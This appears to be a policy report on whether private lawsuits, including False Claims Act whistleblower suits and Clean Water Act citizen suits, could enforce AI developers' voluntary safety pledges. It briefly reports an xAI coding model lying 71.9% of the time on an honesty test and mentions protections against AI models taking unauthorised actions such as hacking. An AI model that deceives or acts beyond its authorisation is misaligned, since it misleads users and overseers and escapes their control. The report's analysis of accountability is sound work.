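# Private lawsuits as a way to enforce AI safety pledges

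## AI safety pledges and the people who could sue over them

A safety pledge is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its models. Since 2023 the largest developers have made such pledges to the US government, at an international summit and in policies on their own websites. Most are voluntary, and courts usually won't hear a complaint from a member of the public who thinks a developer has broken one. One possible remedy is private enforcement, meaning lawsuits by people or organisations other than the government. American law already relies on it to combat fraud against the government, water pollution and false advertising. Whether it would make AI developers keep their pledges or mainly serve the interests of the people who sue depends on what the pledges contain and what those able to sue stand to gain.

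### What developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and report publicly on what each major new model can and cannot do. Other items were much vaguer, such as "empowering trust and safety teams". The original promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force, but there was no penalty for breaking them and no appointed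 monitor.

Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the text recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company committed to publishing a safety framework that sets out risk thresholds and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. A company that could not keep the risk below its thresholds would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model. The text also allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly. The list of signatories later grew to twenty. Eight of them had still not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), although the deadline had passed in February.

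Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and concluded that vague wording makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. That is an obstacle for any plaintiff, because a judge must work out what would break a promise before enforcing it.

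### How well they have kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure compliance. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself made public by 31 December 2024. Two of the authors independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average came to 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Protection of model weights did worst: eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9%, which does not fit the company scores beside it.)

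These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to provide any. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. The scoring also overstates compliance in places, because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking them. The 53% figure is therefore not the share of promises kept, which nobody outside the companies knows.

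Two details of the study matter more for a court than the average. The scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, largely because the wording was ambiguous, and a judge would have to work from the same wording. Companies did best where they had a commercial reason to comply. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, while only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with the government.

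A developer can also rewrite its promise. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic dropped that commitment in the version of 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company acting alone might find the strictest safeguards impossible. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals but expressly does not treat them as "hard commitments".

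In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund argue that the public lost less from the policy change than it seems. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones, and the new policy left existing safeguards in place. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest, weaker promise was better than a strong one the company would not follow. Gallagher, writing for the campaign group the Midas Project, is more critical in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She points out that Anthropic uses a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

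Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to do so. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks while staff built stronger protections against misuse and unauthorised actions such as hacking. Evidently, a company can break a pledge it has made, or do what a pledge would require without being bound by one. But the delay is now at Anthropic's discretion, and an outsider would have no promise to cite if the company cut it short.

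The clearest apparent breach concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to coding models. The pledge sets a numerical limit that a court could interpret and apply. A plaintiff would have a much weaker case over Anthropic's revision, because the Seoul text permits revisions.

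There is also an argument against making pledges enforceable at all, from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Gallagher quotes his view that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to it. Damages would add to that pressure, because a developer owes the safeguards tied to a threshold only once it declares the threshold crossed.

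Events since the rewrite are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. By then the company's policy no longer carried the threat of a pause, but its models had also become much stronger. Five days earlier, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had assessed the company's July models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had extensive access to private data but called it only "plausible" that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that a breach is more likely than not, and would start with far less information than METR had.

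### The routes from a broken pledge to a court

A plaintiff could try several legal theories, but each has a requirement that most outsiders (people who neither work for the developer nor do business with it) cannot meet.

| Route | What the plaintiff must show | Why most outsiders fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A bargain with the developer, and a breach of it | A pledge to the whole world is rarely a bargain with one reader, who gave nothing in return |
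| Deception (consumer and advertising law) | A misleading statement of fact and, usually, a loss of money or sales | They bought nothing and lost no sales because of the pledge, and much of its wording is puffery: praise or aspiration too vague to count as fact |
| Fraud | A statement that the developer knew to be false, or a promise that it never meant to keep, on which the plaintiff relied at a cost | A sincere promise that a developer later abandons is not fraud, and few outsiders relied on it |
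| Charitable trust | Misuse of assets that belong to a charitable purpose | State attorneys general do most of the enforcing, and courts admit few private plaintiffs |
| Statute | Breach of a legal duty, plus a private right of action (a rule that lets private parties sue over it) | Under SB 53 only the state can sue |

Investors can sue more easily than other outsiders. A company that offers shares to the public has to describe its business and risks in a prospectus, and federal securities law lets buyers of the shares sue over a materially false statement in it. Anthropic's statement about its research threshold is now in such a filing. But investors would sue for the fall in the share price, which may have little to do with how dangerous the breach was.

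Tort law compensates people for injuries, so it applies only after harm has occurred. A pledge could still be evidence in a tort lawsuit. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-minded industry standards as a strong sign of negligence. The paper also describes two limits of tort lawsuits. First, the victim has to show that the developer's conduct caused the injury through the model, and the victim of a bank theft may never learn that the thief used AI. Second, a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages is weaker for the largest disasters, which safety frameworks exist to prevent.

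### Standing in federal and state courts

Even with a good legal theory, a plaintiff needs standing, the link to the harm that they must show before a court will hear the case. In federal courts, this requirement comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits judges to actual "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff needs a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it. In *Lujan*, wildlife groups challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting on endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two members swore that they had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return some day, which the Court found insufficient. The statute allowed "any person" to sue,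 but the Court held that Congress could not turn everyone's shared interest in lawful government into a personal injury through such a clause.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) tightened the rule for private defendants. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people in a class action as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other security threats. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. For the other 6,332 the false alert stayed in TransUnion's files, and the Court, by five votes to four, held that they could not recover damages over it, whatever the statute provided. A risk of harm that had never come about was not enough. (An imminent and substantial risk may still support a request for an order to stop the conduct.)

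Together, the two rulings keep lawsuits over most safety pledges out of federal court. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, it has only exposed people to a risk, and that risk is the same for everyone.

Article III does not bind state courts, so each state decides who may sue in its own courts. Many states copy the federal test, but some do not. North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that its state constitution requires no injury in fact where a statute grants the right to sue. California's legislature and voters can also allow suits by plaintiffs who have suffered no injury. A defendant gains little by moving such a case to federal court, because a federal judge who finds no standing must send it back. A state could therefore create a right to sue over safety pledges in its own courts, even if no federal court could hear the cases.

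### When a plaintiff sues

Having a right to sue does not mean that anyone will use it. A plaintiff who weighs gains against costs sues when

*p*(*sR* + *F*) + *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *R* the recovery, *s* the share of it that the plaintiff keeps, *F* the legal fees that the loser repays, *G* any gain that does not depend on winning, and *C* the cost of the suit.

In a hypothetical case, a subscriber who paid $240 has an even chance of recovering it through a suit that costs $500,000. The expected gain is $120, so the subscriber doesn't sue. If a fee-shifting rule makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal costs, the expected gain rises to $250,120, about half the cost of the suit. Fee shifting alone doesn't make a risky suit worthwhile, because the plaintiff still bears the whole cost if the suit fails. If a statute also sets a $10 million penalty and gives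 the plaintiff a quarter of it, the expected gain rises to about $1.5 million and the subscriber sues.

The plaintiff receives *G* whether or not it wins, so suing is worthwhile when its chance of winning, *p*, exceeds (*C* − *G*)/(*sR* + *F*). As *G* rises towards *C*, this threshold falls to zero, and once *G* exceeds *C* the plaintiff gains by suing however weak the claim. A large *G* therefore suggests a strategic suit, one whose main payoff does not depend on better compliance. That payoff might be damage to a rival, publicity, or a quick settlement from a defendant that wants to avoid legal bills. (A settlement that reflects a real chance of losing belongs with *pR*.) A large *G* does not prove that a suit is strategic, because a campaign group may value publicity as a way to shame developers into compliance, in which case *G* is aligned with the public interest.

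For most outsiders with a grievance about a safety pledge, *R* is close to zero and *F* is zero, since American litigants normally pay their own lawyers. The rule then reduces to *G* > *C*. Under present law, the people who sue over AI pledges will tend to have something else to gain, so their suits are a poor guide to how plaintiffs would behave under a statute that paid them for winning.

The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1982 that private incentives can produce too few or too many lawsuits for society's good. A suit benefits society if the harm it prevents, by deterring the defendant and others, outweighs the legal costs of both sides and the court. A plaintiff deciding whether to sue considers neither the prevented harm nor anyone else's costs. Too few people therefore sue over dangerous breaches that have not yet hurt anyone, as when a developer skips a test for help with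 biological weapons and no harm results. If a breach is trivial but easy to prove and brings a large award, there may be too many suits, for instance over a safety report published two weeks late under a law with a fixed daily penalty.

### Telling compliance from strategy

Motives are hard to observe, so any system of private lawsuits has to be judged by its results. The same tests apply to suits by whistleblowers, environmental groups, bounty hunters, competitors and consumers.

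The most important test of a lawsuit's effect is whether measured conduct changed compared with similar firms that nobody sued, such as whether a factory discharged less or a company stopped making the false claim. A settlement or a new compliance policy does not count by itself. Often the best available evidence concerns specific deterrence, a fall in the kind of misconduct that the suits targeted, and the defendant may have switched to another kind.

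It also matters whether the suits targeted serious violations. If plaintiffs mostly pursue breaches that are cheap to prove, or defendants that settle quickly, while more serious breaches go unchallenged, then they are choosing cases for the payoff. For AI pledges, that would mean many suits over late paperwork and few over skipped tests.

The last test is who received the relief. Money can go to the people harmed, the treasury, the plaintiff or the lawyers, and a court order can protect the public or only a competitor's sales. Plaintiffs need some payment, because without it *sR* is zero and nobody sues, but the payment is a defect when the suit produces nothing else.

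## Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act is the main federal law against defrauding the US government, and private people bring most of the suits under it. Congress passed the Act in 1863, when contractors were cheating the Union army, and strengthened it in 1986. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss plus a fixed penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues in the government's name for a share of the money recovered. The relator is often an employee who saw the fraud from inside, but can also be a competitor. No other American system of private enforcement offers better evidence on whether lawsuits change conduct. The Act also already covers some false statements that an AI developer might make when selling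 to the government.

### From filing to recovery

In 2019 Dr. Clarissa Zafirov sued her employer, a Florida medical group, and several related companies. She alleged that they had reported false diagnoses to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. The Eleventh Circuit's appeals ruling in her case, *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), describes how such a suit proceeds.

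The relator files the complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, so the defendant may not know the suit exists. The Justice Department has 60 days to investigate but usually asks for more time. *The Price of Private Enforcement Under the False Claims Act* (Kwok, 2011) found that half of the suits stayed sealed for more than 437 days. The Department can then join the suit and take it over, or decline and leave the relator to continue alone, as it did with Zafirov.

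The Department of Justice can also have the suit dismissed over the relator's objection, even if it declined to join at first. Under a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, judges must grant such a request in "all but the most exceptional cases". A relator who wants to settle or drop the suit needs the Department's consent. These powers make the Department a gatekeeper that can take over, limit or end a private suit. They seriously hinder strategic suits, because a relator can't file a weak claim and then take a private payment to abandon it.

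A successful relator receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joined the suit and 25% to 30% if it did not. The defendant also pays the relator's legal fees. Because damages are tripled, a relator who litigates alone can receive as much as $9 million for a fraud that cost the government $10 million.

Two rules reserve this money for people who bring new information. Under the first-to-file bar, nobody else can bring a related suit on the same facts while the first is pending. This encourages relators to file quickly, when they might otherwise wait for the government's losses, and therefore their reward, to grow. The public-disclosure bar excludes allegations that have already appeared in the news or in certain government reports and hearings, unless the relator is an original source of the information or the government opposes dismissal. This bar would probably have blocked a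 suit by an outsider relying on press reports about xAI's honesty scores, even if xAI had made its promise to the government.

### Record figures, partly on appeal

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 980 the year before and 712 the year before that, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. Settlements and judgments under the Act that year, including those in cases the government had started itself, came to $6.89 billion, the highest annual total in the Act's history. Qui tam suits accounted for $5.34 billion of this, including $2.29 billion from suits the government had declined to join.

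The government has yet to collect most of that $2.29 billion. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, a review by a group that supports whistleblowers, notes that the sum includes $1.6 billion from a judgment against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, and $290 million from one against CVS Caremark, which manages prescription-drug plans. Both companies appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. The two judgments make up more than four fifths of the year's total from declined suits.

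The Justice Department did not defend the Janssen verdict as it stood. In August 2025 it told the Third Circuit that the trial judge had made several legal errors, according to a news item on Law360's page for *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*. The court heard the appeal in March 2026, and the case then went to mediation.

The statistics include judgments that defendants have not yet paid. The 2025 total also includes a $948.8 million judgment against the pharmacy company Omnicare, which TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* lists among the year's main results. Relators receive their share only from money the government has collected, so they got $330 million in 2025, or 6% of the qui tam total, compared with about 16% since 1986.

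The rise in filings may reflect a new kind of relator. TAF Coalition reports that the Department appears to attribute the rise to "data miners", who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. The group says almost all of the increase came from outside health care and defence, but the share in the Department's tables is about 70%. Data miners have no inside knowledge, so the older research on whistleblowers may not apply to them. Most of their suits are too recent to have produced results.

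### What happened to Medicare spending

The amounts recovered do not show whether anyone's conduct changed. The best evidence on that is *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis 2023). The paper groups 29 Justice Department press releases about settlements with hundreds of health care providers into four case studies by type of fraud, and measures how Medicare spending on each type changed after the first whistleblower sued.

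| Alleged fraud | First suit | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their cost reports to collect "outlier" payments, which Medicare adds for very expensive patients | 2002 | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| Allergan promoted Botox for headaches and other unapproved uses | 2007 | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals kept patients overnight for kyphoplasty, a spine procedure that rarely requires it | 2005 | $214 million | $281 million |
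| Hospitals admitted patients who needed only observation or outpatient care | 2004 | $172 million | $1.2 billion |
| Total | | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

Leder-Luis used synthetic controls to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the lawsuits. Each control is a mix of comparison series, weighted to track the disputed spending before the suit. Any gap between the two after the suit is the estimated effect. The comparison series mostly covered other types of care that no whistleblower had challenged during the period. For unnecessary admissions, they came from hospitals in states where nobody had sued over the practice.

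Spending on a successful fraud grows unusually fast, so few other types of care show the same growth at the same time. Leder-Luis therefore shifted the comparison series in time. If spending on another treatment rose the same way two years later, it could still serve as a comparison. Leder-Luis also subtracted spending that moved elsewhere. After the kyphoplasty suits, hospital spending on short stays fell by $539 million, but outpatient spending on spine procedures rose by $258 million, for a net saving of $281 million.

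As a check, Leder-Luis ran the same calculation on each comparison series as though a whistleblower had sued over it. The outlier saving was larger than all of these false effects, and the fall in overnight kyphoplasty was larger than 26 of 30. The total saving depends heavily on the assumed trend. It was $5.6 billion if spending would have stayed flat without the suits, and $13.7 billion if spending would have kept rising in a straight line. Removing shocks common to all types of care gave an estimate of $27.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate is almost three times the settlements.

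A more serious weakness is that the outlier case accounts for 92% of the savings. The other three cases saved about $1.5 billion, compared with settlements of just under $1 billion. Medicare also rewrote the outlier formula in 2003, within a year of the first suit, to close the loophole that hospitals had exploited. Some of the fall in payments was probably due to the new formula. The other cases still suggest that lawsuits reduced the conduct they targeted, but the savings were closer to the value of the settlements than to ten times that value.

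Botox is the exception. The government approved the drug for migraine about two months after Allergan settled, so much of the conduct the whistleblowers had challenged became legal. The settlement punished past marketing but did not reduce later spending.

The federal government spent little on the suits. Leder-Luis estimated that the roughly 445 health care suits filed in fiscal 2018 cost the Justice Department, the health department's lawyers and the courts at most $108.5 million in total. The figure is deliberately high because it counts nearly all the Justice Department's civil work on health care fraud. The parties' own legal costs were about $109 million, by a rougher calculation. Neither figure includes what honest providers spent to avoid lawsuits.

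The study covers large, successful cases. Leder-Luis selected the four groups of cases with more than $100 million in settlements that could be traced in Medicare's data, and they represent about 7% of the money from health care whistleblower settlements. Suits that failed may have deterred nobody. The study also doesn't compare the system with one that has no private suits. The government might have found some of the frauds through its own audits, in which case the whistleblowers deserve less credit. But fear of whistleblowers may also have prevented frauds that never appeared in the data, a benefit the estimates leave out.

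Medicare's billing records, which cover billions of claims, made the study possible. Nobody has a comparable record of the safety tests that AI developers have run or skipped, so a similar law for safety pledges would be much harder to evaluate.

### Whether the cost of suing keeps out weak claims

If a relator can gain only the bounty, the earlier rule for when a plaintiff sues reduces to *psR* > *C*, meaning the expected bounty must exceed the cost of the suit. Leder-Luis uses this model. A relator's lawyers usually work for part of the bounty and get nothing if they lose, so they have a reason to turn away weak claims, and the cost of suing acts as a screen.

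Suppose a fraud cost the government $10 million and the recovery would be triple that, or $30 million. A relator receiving a quarter of the recovery would get $7.5 million. If the suit costs $1.5 million, it is financially worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 20%. For a $100 million fraud, the threshold drops to 2% if the suit costs the same. The cost of suing therefore deters weak claims well when the alleged fraud is small, but poorly when it is large.

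It may also fail because filing is much cheaper than litigating. A law firm could file many thinly supported complaints, let the Justice Department investigate them at public expense, and pursue only those the Department joins. Kwok's *The Private Enforcement of Government Interests Under the False Claims Act* looked for such "filing mills" and did not find them.

The critics' best evidence is the number of suits that recover nothing. Of 3,269 health care suits that ended between 1986 and 2012, Leder-Luis found that only 35.7% recovered any money. The number of successful suits levelled off at about 75 a year in the mid-1990s while total filings kept growing, so most of the additional suits ended in dismissal. The amount recovered did rise, from $81 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012. Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of merit, because a relator with a sound claim may run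 out of money and a nervous defendant may settle a weak one.

Whether the Department joins a suit strongly predicts the result. It joined 32% of the health care suits, and 91% of those ended in the government's favour. The same figures imply that only about 10% of the others did. This could be because the Department recognises good cases or because defendants settle once they face the government, and the figures are consistent with both. In a theoretical model by Depoorter and De Mot, summarised by Kwok, the government joins the largest cases and also small ones that no relator would pursue alone. If the model is right, the Department sometimes declines to join only because it expects the relator to manage without help.

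Critics also blame professional plaintiffs and specialist lawyers for flooding the courts with weak suits. Engstrom (2012), in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, tested both complaints on more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. Relators who sued repeatedly won less often than those who sued once, but they recovered substantially more when they won. Specialist law firms won more often than inexperienced ones and exposed larger frauds. The specialist firms' record is hard to reconcile with the complaint against them, though part of their success may come from whistleblowers with strong evidence choosing well-known firms.

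Another dispute concerns the size of the bounty. *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* (2020), by the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, proposes capping awards at $15 million, arguing that this is enough to persuade any whistleblower to sue. Some whistleblowers have received more than $100 million. A cap would save the government money if they would still have sued for $15 million. But their lawyers also decide whether to spend years on a case, and a cap would reduce what they can earn from cases involving the largest frauds.

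Kwok tried to measure how relators respond to money. Until October 2004, many had to pay tax on the part of the award that went to their lawyers. After Congress changed the rule, a typical relator subject to that tax kept 60% of the award instead of about 49%, an increase of 23%. Kwok compared successful suits filed in the two years before and after the change and found that suits worth less than $440,000 made up a larger share afterward. Kwok concluded that relators with large claims would sue anyway, but that paying relators a higher percentage might lead to more small suits.

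This evidence is weak. Kwok had only 105 successful suits before the tax change and 54 after it, and many of the later ones were still under seal. Something else was evidently pushing case values down, because the median fell most sharply before the tax change, from about $2.1 million in the first year of the comparison to just under $1 million in the second.

Even a well-chosen percentage does not reward prevention, because the bounty depends on what the government has already lost. As Leder-Luis points out, a small fraud that would continue for decades may not be worth a lawyer's time, although stopping it would save the government a lot of money.

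### The constitutional challenge

Relators usually lose nothing to the fraud themselves, yet federal courts hear their suits. The Supreme Court explained why in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). Jonathan Stevens had accused his former employer, a state agency, of overbilling the federal government for its employees' time. The Court held that the hope of a bounty does not give a relator standing, because someone who bets on the outcome of a case has the same sort of interest in it. But the fraud had injured the government, and the Act transfers part of the government's claim to the relator, much as a creditor can sell a debt to someone who then sues to collect it. The long history of qui tam suits in England and the early United States supported this reading. (Stevens still lost, because the Act does not let relators sue states.)

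Under *Stevens*, Congress could get around the standing rules that keep most suits over safety pledges out of federal court, provided that a breach injures the government. Overcharging a federal agency clearly counts as such an injury. The Court also described the violation of a federal law as an injury to the government's sovereignty, so breaking a pledge might be enough if a statute made pledges binding, just as violating the patent-marking statute was enough for suits under its bounty provision.

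The Court expressly left open whether these suits violate Article II of the Constitution. A relator who sues in the government's name arguably exercises some executive power without answering to the president. Defendants rely on the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must appoint its officers; the Take Care Clause, which requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed; and the Vesting Clause, which places the executive power in the president alone.

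In 2024 a federal trial judge accepted the first of these arguments in Zafirov's case, holding that relators are improperly appointed officers, and dismissed the suit after five years of litigation. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. It found that a relator is not an officer because an officer must hold a continuing position, whereas a relator's role ends with the case, brings at most a single payment, and cannot pass to a successor. Four other appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges.

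The constitutional dispute remains open because the Eleventh Circuit sent the Take Care and Vesting arguments back to the trial judge and did not decide whether relators exercise significant government authority. Three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in these questions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). In 2023 Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, and Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said the Court should consider the issue in a suitable case.

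Janssen has raised all three objections in the Third Circuit, although mediation may end that case before the court rules. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that another challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Two judges there have openly questioned the whistleblower system. The Sixth Circuit refused to reopen the question in January 2026.

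The government's best answer to the Take Care objection is probably that the president still supervises how the law is enforced, because government lawyers can end almost any qui tam case. In a similar system for AI pledges, strong government control would make federal private enforcement easier to defend in court, but it would also let the administration of the day protect a developer it favours. Article II binds only the federal government, so states do not face the Take Care objection, and California already has its own False Claims Act.

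### From cybersecurity promises to AI safety claims

Whistleblowers already use the Act against companies that break security promises to the government. Brian Markus, the former head of cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued the company, alleging it had won defence and NASA contracts by misstating how far it complied with their security rules. The government declined to join the suit. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, after the trial began, and Markus received $2.61 million.

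A case against the gene-sequencing company Illumina is closer to a broken safety pledge. The government alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software while claiming to meet recognised cybersecurity standards. It argued that the claims were false whether or not any hacker had broken in. This legal theory requires no accident or injured user, because the government's loss is that it paid for security it did not get. Illumina settled for $9.8 million in July 2025 without admitting liability. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* confirms that such cases against contractors and recipients of federal grants continued that year. These settlements show that relators can use the Act against false security promises, but nobody has measured whether the settlements improved contractors' security.

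An AI developer that sells to the government could face the same kind of suit. The relator would have to show that the developer made a false statement in connection with a claim for federal money, that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, and that the statement was material. For example, a statement would qualify if the developer told an agency it had completed a required test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, but had never run the test. As in ordinary fraud law, a sincere promise to test future models would not qualify. But if the contract makes testing a condition, a later invoice that conceals the missing tests may itself be misleading.

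Materiality is the hardest requirement to meet. The Act defines a material statement as one with a natural tendency to influence payment. The Supreme Court applied this definition strictly in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about a clinic that had billed the public insurance programme Medicaid for mental health treatment by unqualified staff. An agency cannot make every rule material by labelling it a condition of payment, though the label counts as evidence. Minor breaches are not material. If the government knew of a violation and paid in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the violation was not material.

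Most safety pledges would fail this test today. If no contract mentions the safety framework on a developer's website and no purchasing official has read it, the framework has no obvious influence on payment. Disclosing a breach may also protect the developer. If xAI had sold the government its coding model, and officials had seen the 71.9% rate of lying and kept paying, xAI could argue that the 50% limit was immaterial. An agency could improve a future relator's chances by writing specific tests into its contracts and refusing to pay when a developer skips them.

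The price of the contract would also determine whether anyone sued. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a court treated the whole $200 million as lost, triple damages would be $600 million and the relator's share would be between $90 million and $180 million. The following month OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 a year. Triple damages on a $1 loss would be $3, leaving little to recover beyond the fixed penalties of up to about $28,000 for each false claim. A relator in such a case could be unable to find a lawyer, even if the skipped test endangered the public as much as it would have under a $200 million contract.

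A suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine suggests what might happen when the government wants the product. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three of the vaccine's trial sites. She complained about departures from the trial's rules, first to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the FDA. Her suit alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA manipulated data, and that the FDA would not otherwise have authorised the vaccine, which the government then bought. The Justice Department first declined to join the suit and later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence.

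The Fifth Circuit's *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (2026) upheld the dismissal on 13 November. No court tried Jackson's allegations, which may well have been wrong. If an employee sued an AI developer for faking safety tests, the government could likewise seek dismissal, and the agencies using the model might want to keep it. The court also rejected Jackson's separate claim that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation. The Act protects employees who try to stop fraud against the government, and the trial judge had found that Jackson did not adequately allege that she had tried to do so or that Ventavia knew of it. A safety researcher who reports a skipped test without connecting it to a federal payment could be fired and then lose a retaliation suit.

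## Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act of 1972 allows citizen suits, in which members of the public enforce a regulatory duty against the violator. Plaintiffs can sue polluters but receive no share of the penalties. *Now More Than Ever* (May, 2011) describes the citizen suit as borrowing from qui tam suits "without the bounty". *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025) recounts that supporters of the Act proposed giving plaintiffs part of the fines, because they feared that few violations would otherwise reach a court. Congress left that provision out. However, the Act gives plaintiffs evidence that a False Claims Act relator rarely has, because polluters must measure their own discharges and report the results. An outsider can therefore prove a violation without help from an employee.

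### From a monitoring report to a settlement

A factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river. The permit usually sets numerical limits, such as how many milligrams of zinc a litre of wastewater may contain, and specifies how often the holder must take samples. The holder sends the results to the regulator in regular monitoring reports, which the public can read. Knowingly falsifying a report is a crime.

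Section 505 of the Act, *Citizen suits* in the U.S. Code, lets anyone with an interest that "is or may be adversely affected" sue a polluter that is violating a discharge limit or another permit condition. The plaintiff must first notify the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency, and then usually wait 60 days. This gives the polluter time to fix the problem and the government time to bring its own case. If the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the violation in court, a citizen can't start a separate suit but can join the government's case if it is in federal court. Penalties that an agency imposes without going to court block some citizen suits but not all, as the full First Circuit ruled in a case covered by Law360's *Enforcement Doesn't Bar All CWA Citizen Suits, 1st Circ. Says*.

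If the plaintiff wins, the judge can order the polluter to comply and impose a penalty of up to about $68,000 a day for each violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury. The judge can also make the polluter pay the plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses. If the parties want a judge to make their settlement a court order, the Justice Department and the EPA have 45 days to review it first.

Suppose a metal-plating factory has a monthly average limit of 1.5 milligrams of zinc per litre. Its own reports show averages of 2.1 in June, 1.9 in July and 2.4 in August. A local river group finds the reports and sends a notice. Several courts treat a breach of a monthly average as a violation on every day of that month, so the three months would count as 92 days of violations, with a maximum penalty of about $6.3 million. A judge would probably impose much less, after considering how serious the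 violations were, how much money the factory saved and whether it tried to comply. The factory would have little chance of disputing violations shown in its own reports, and it is liable whether or not anyone intended them. If the zinc is still too high after 60 days, the group can sue. The factory will probably agree to install better treatment, pay the group's legal costs and fund an environmental project.

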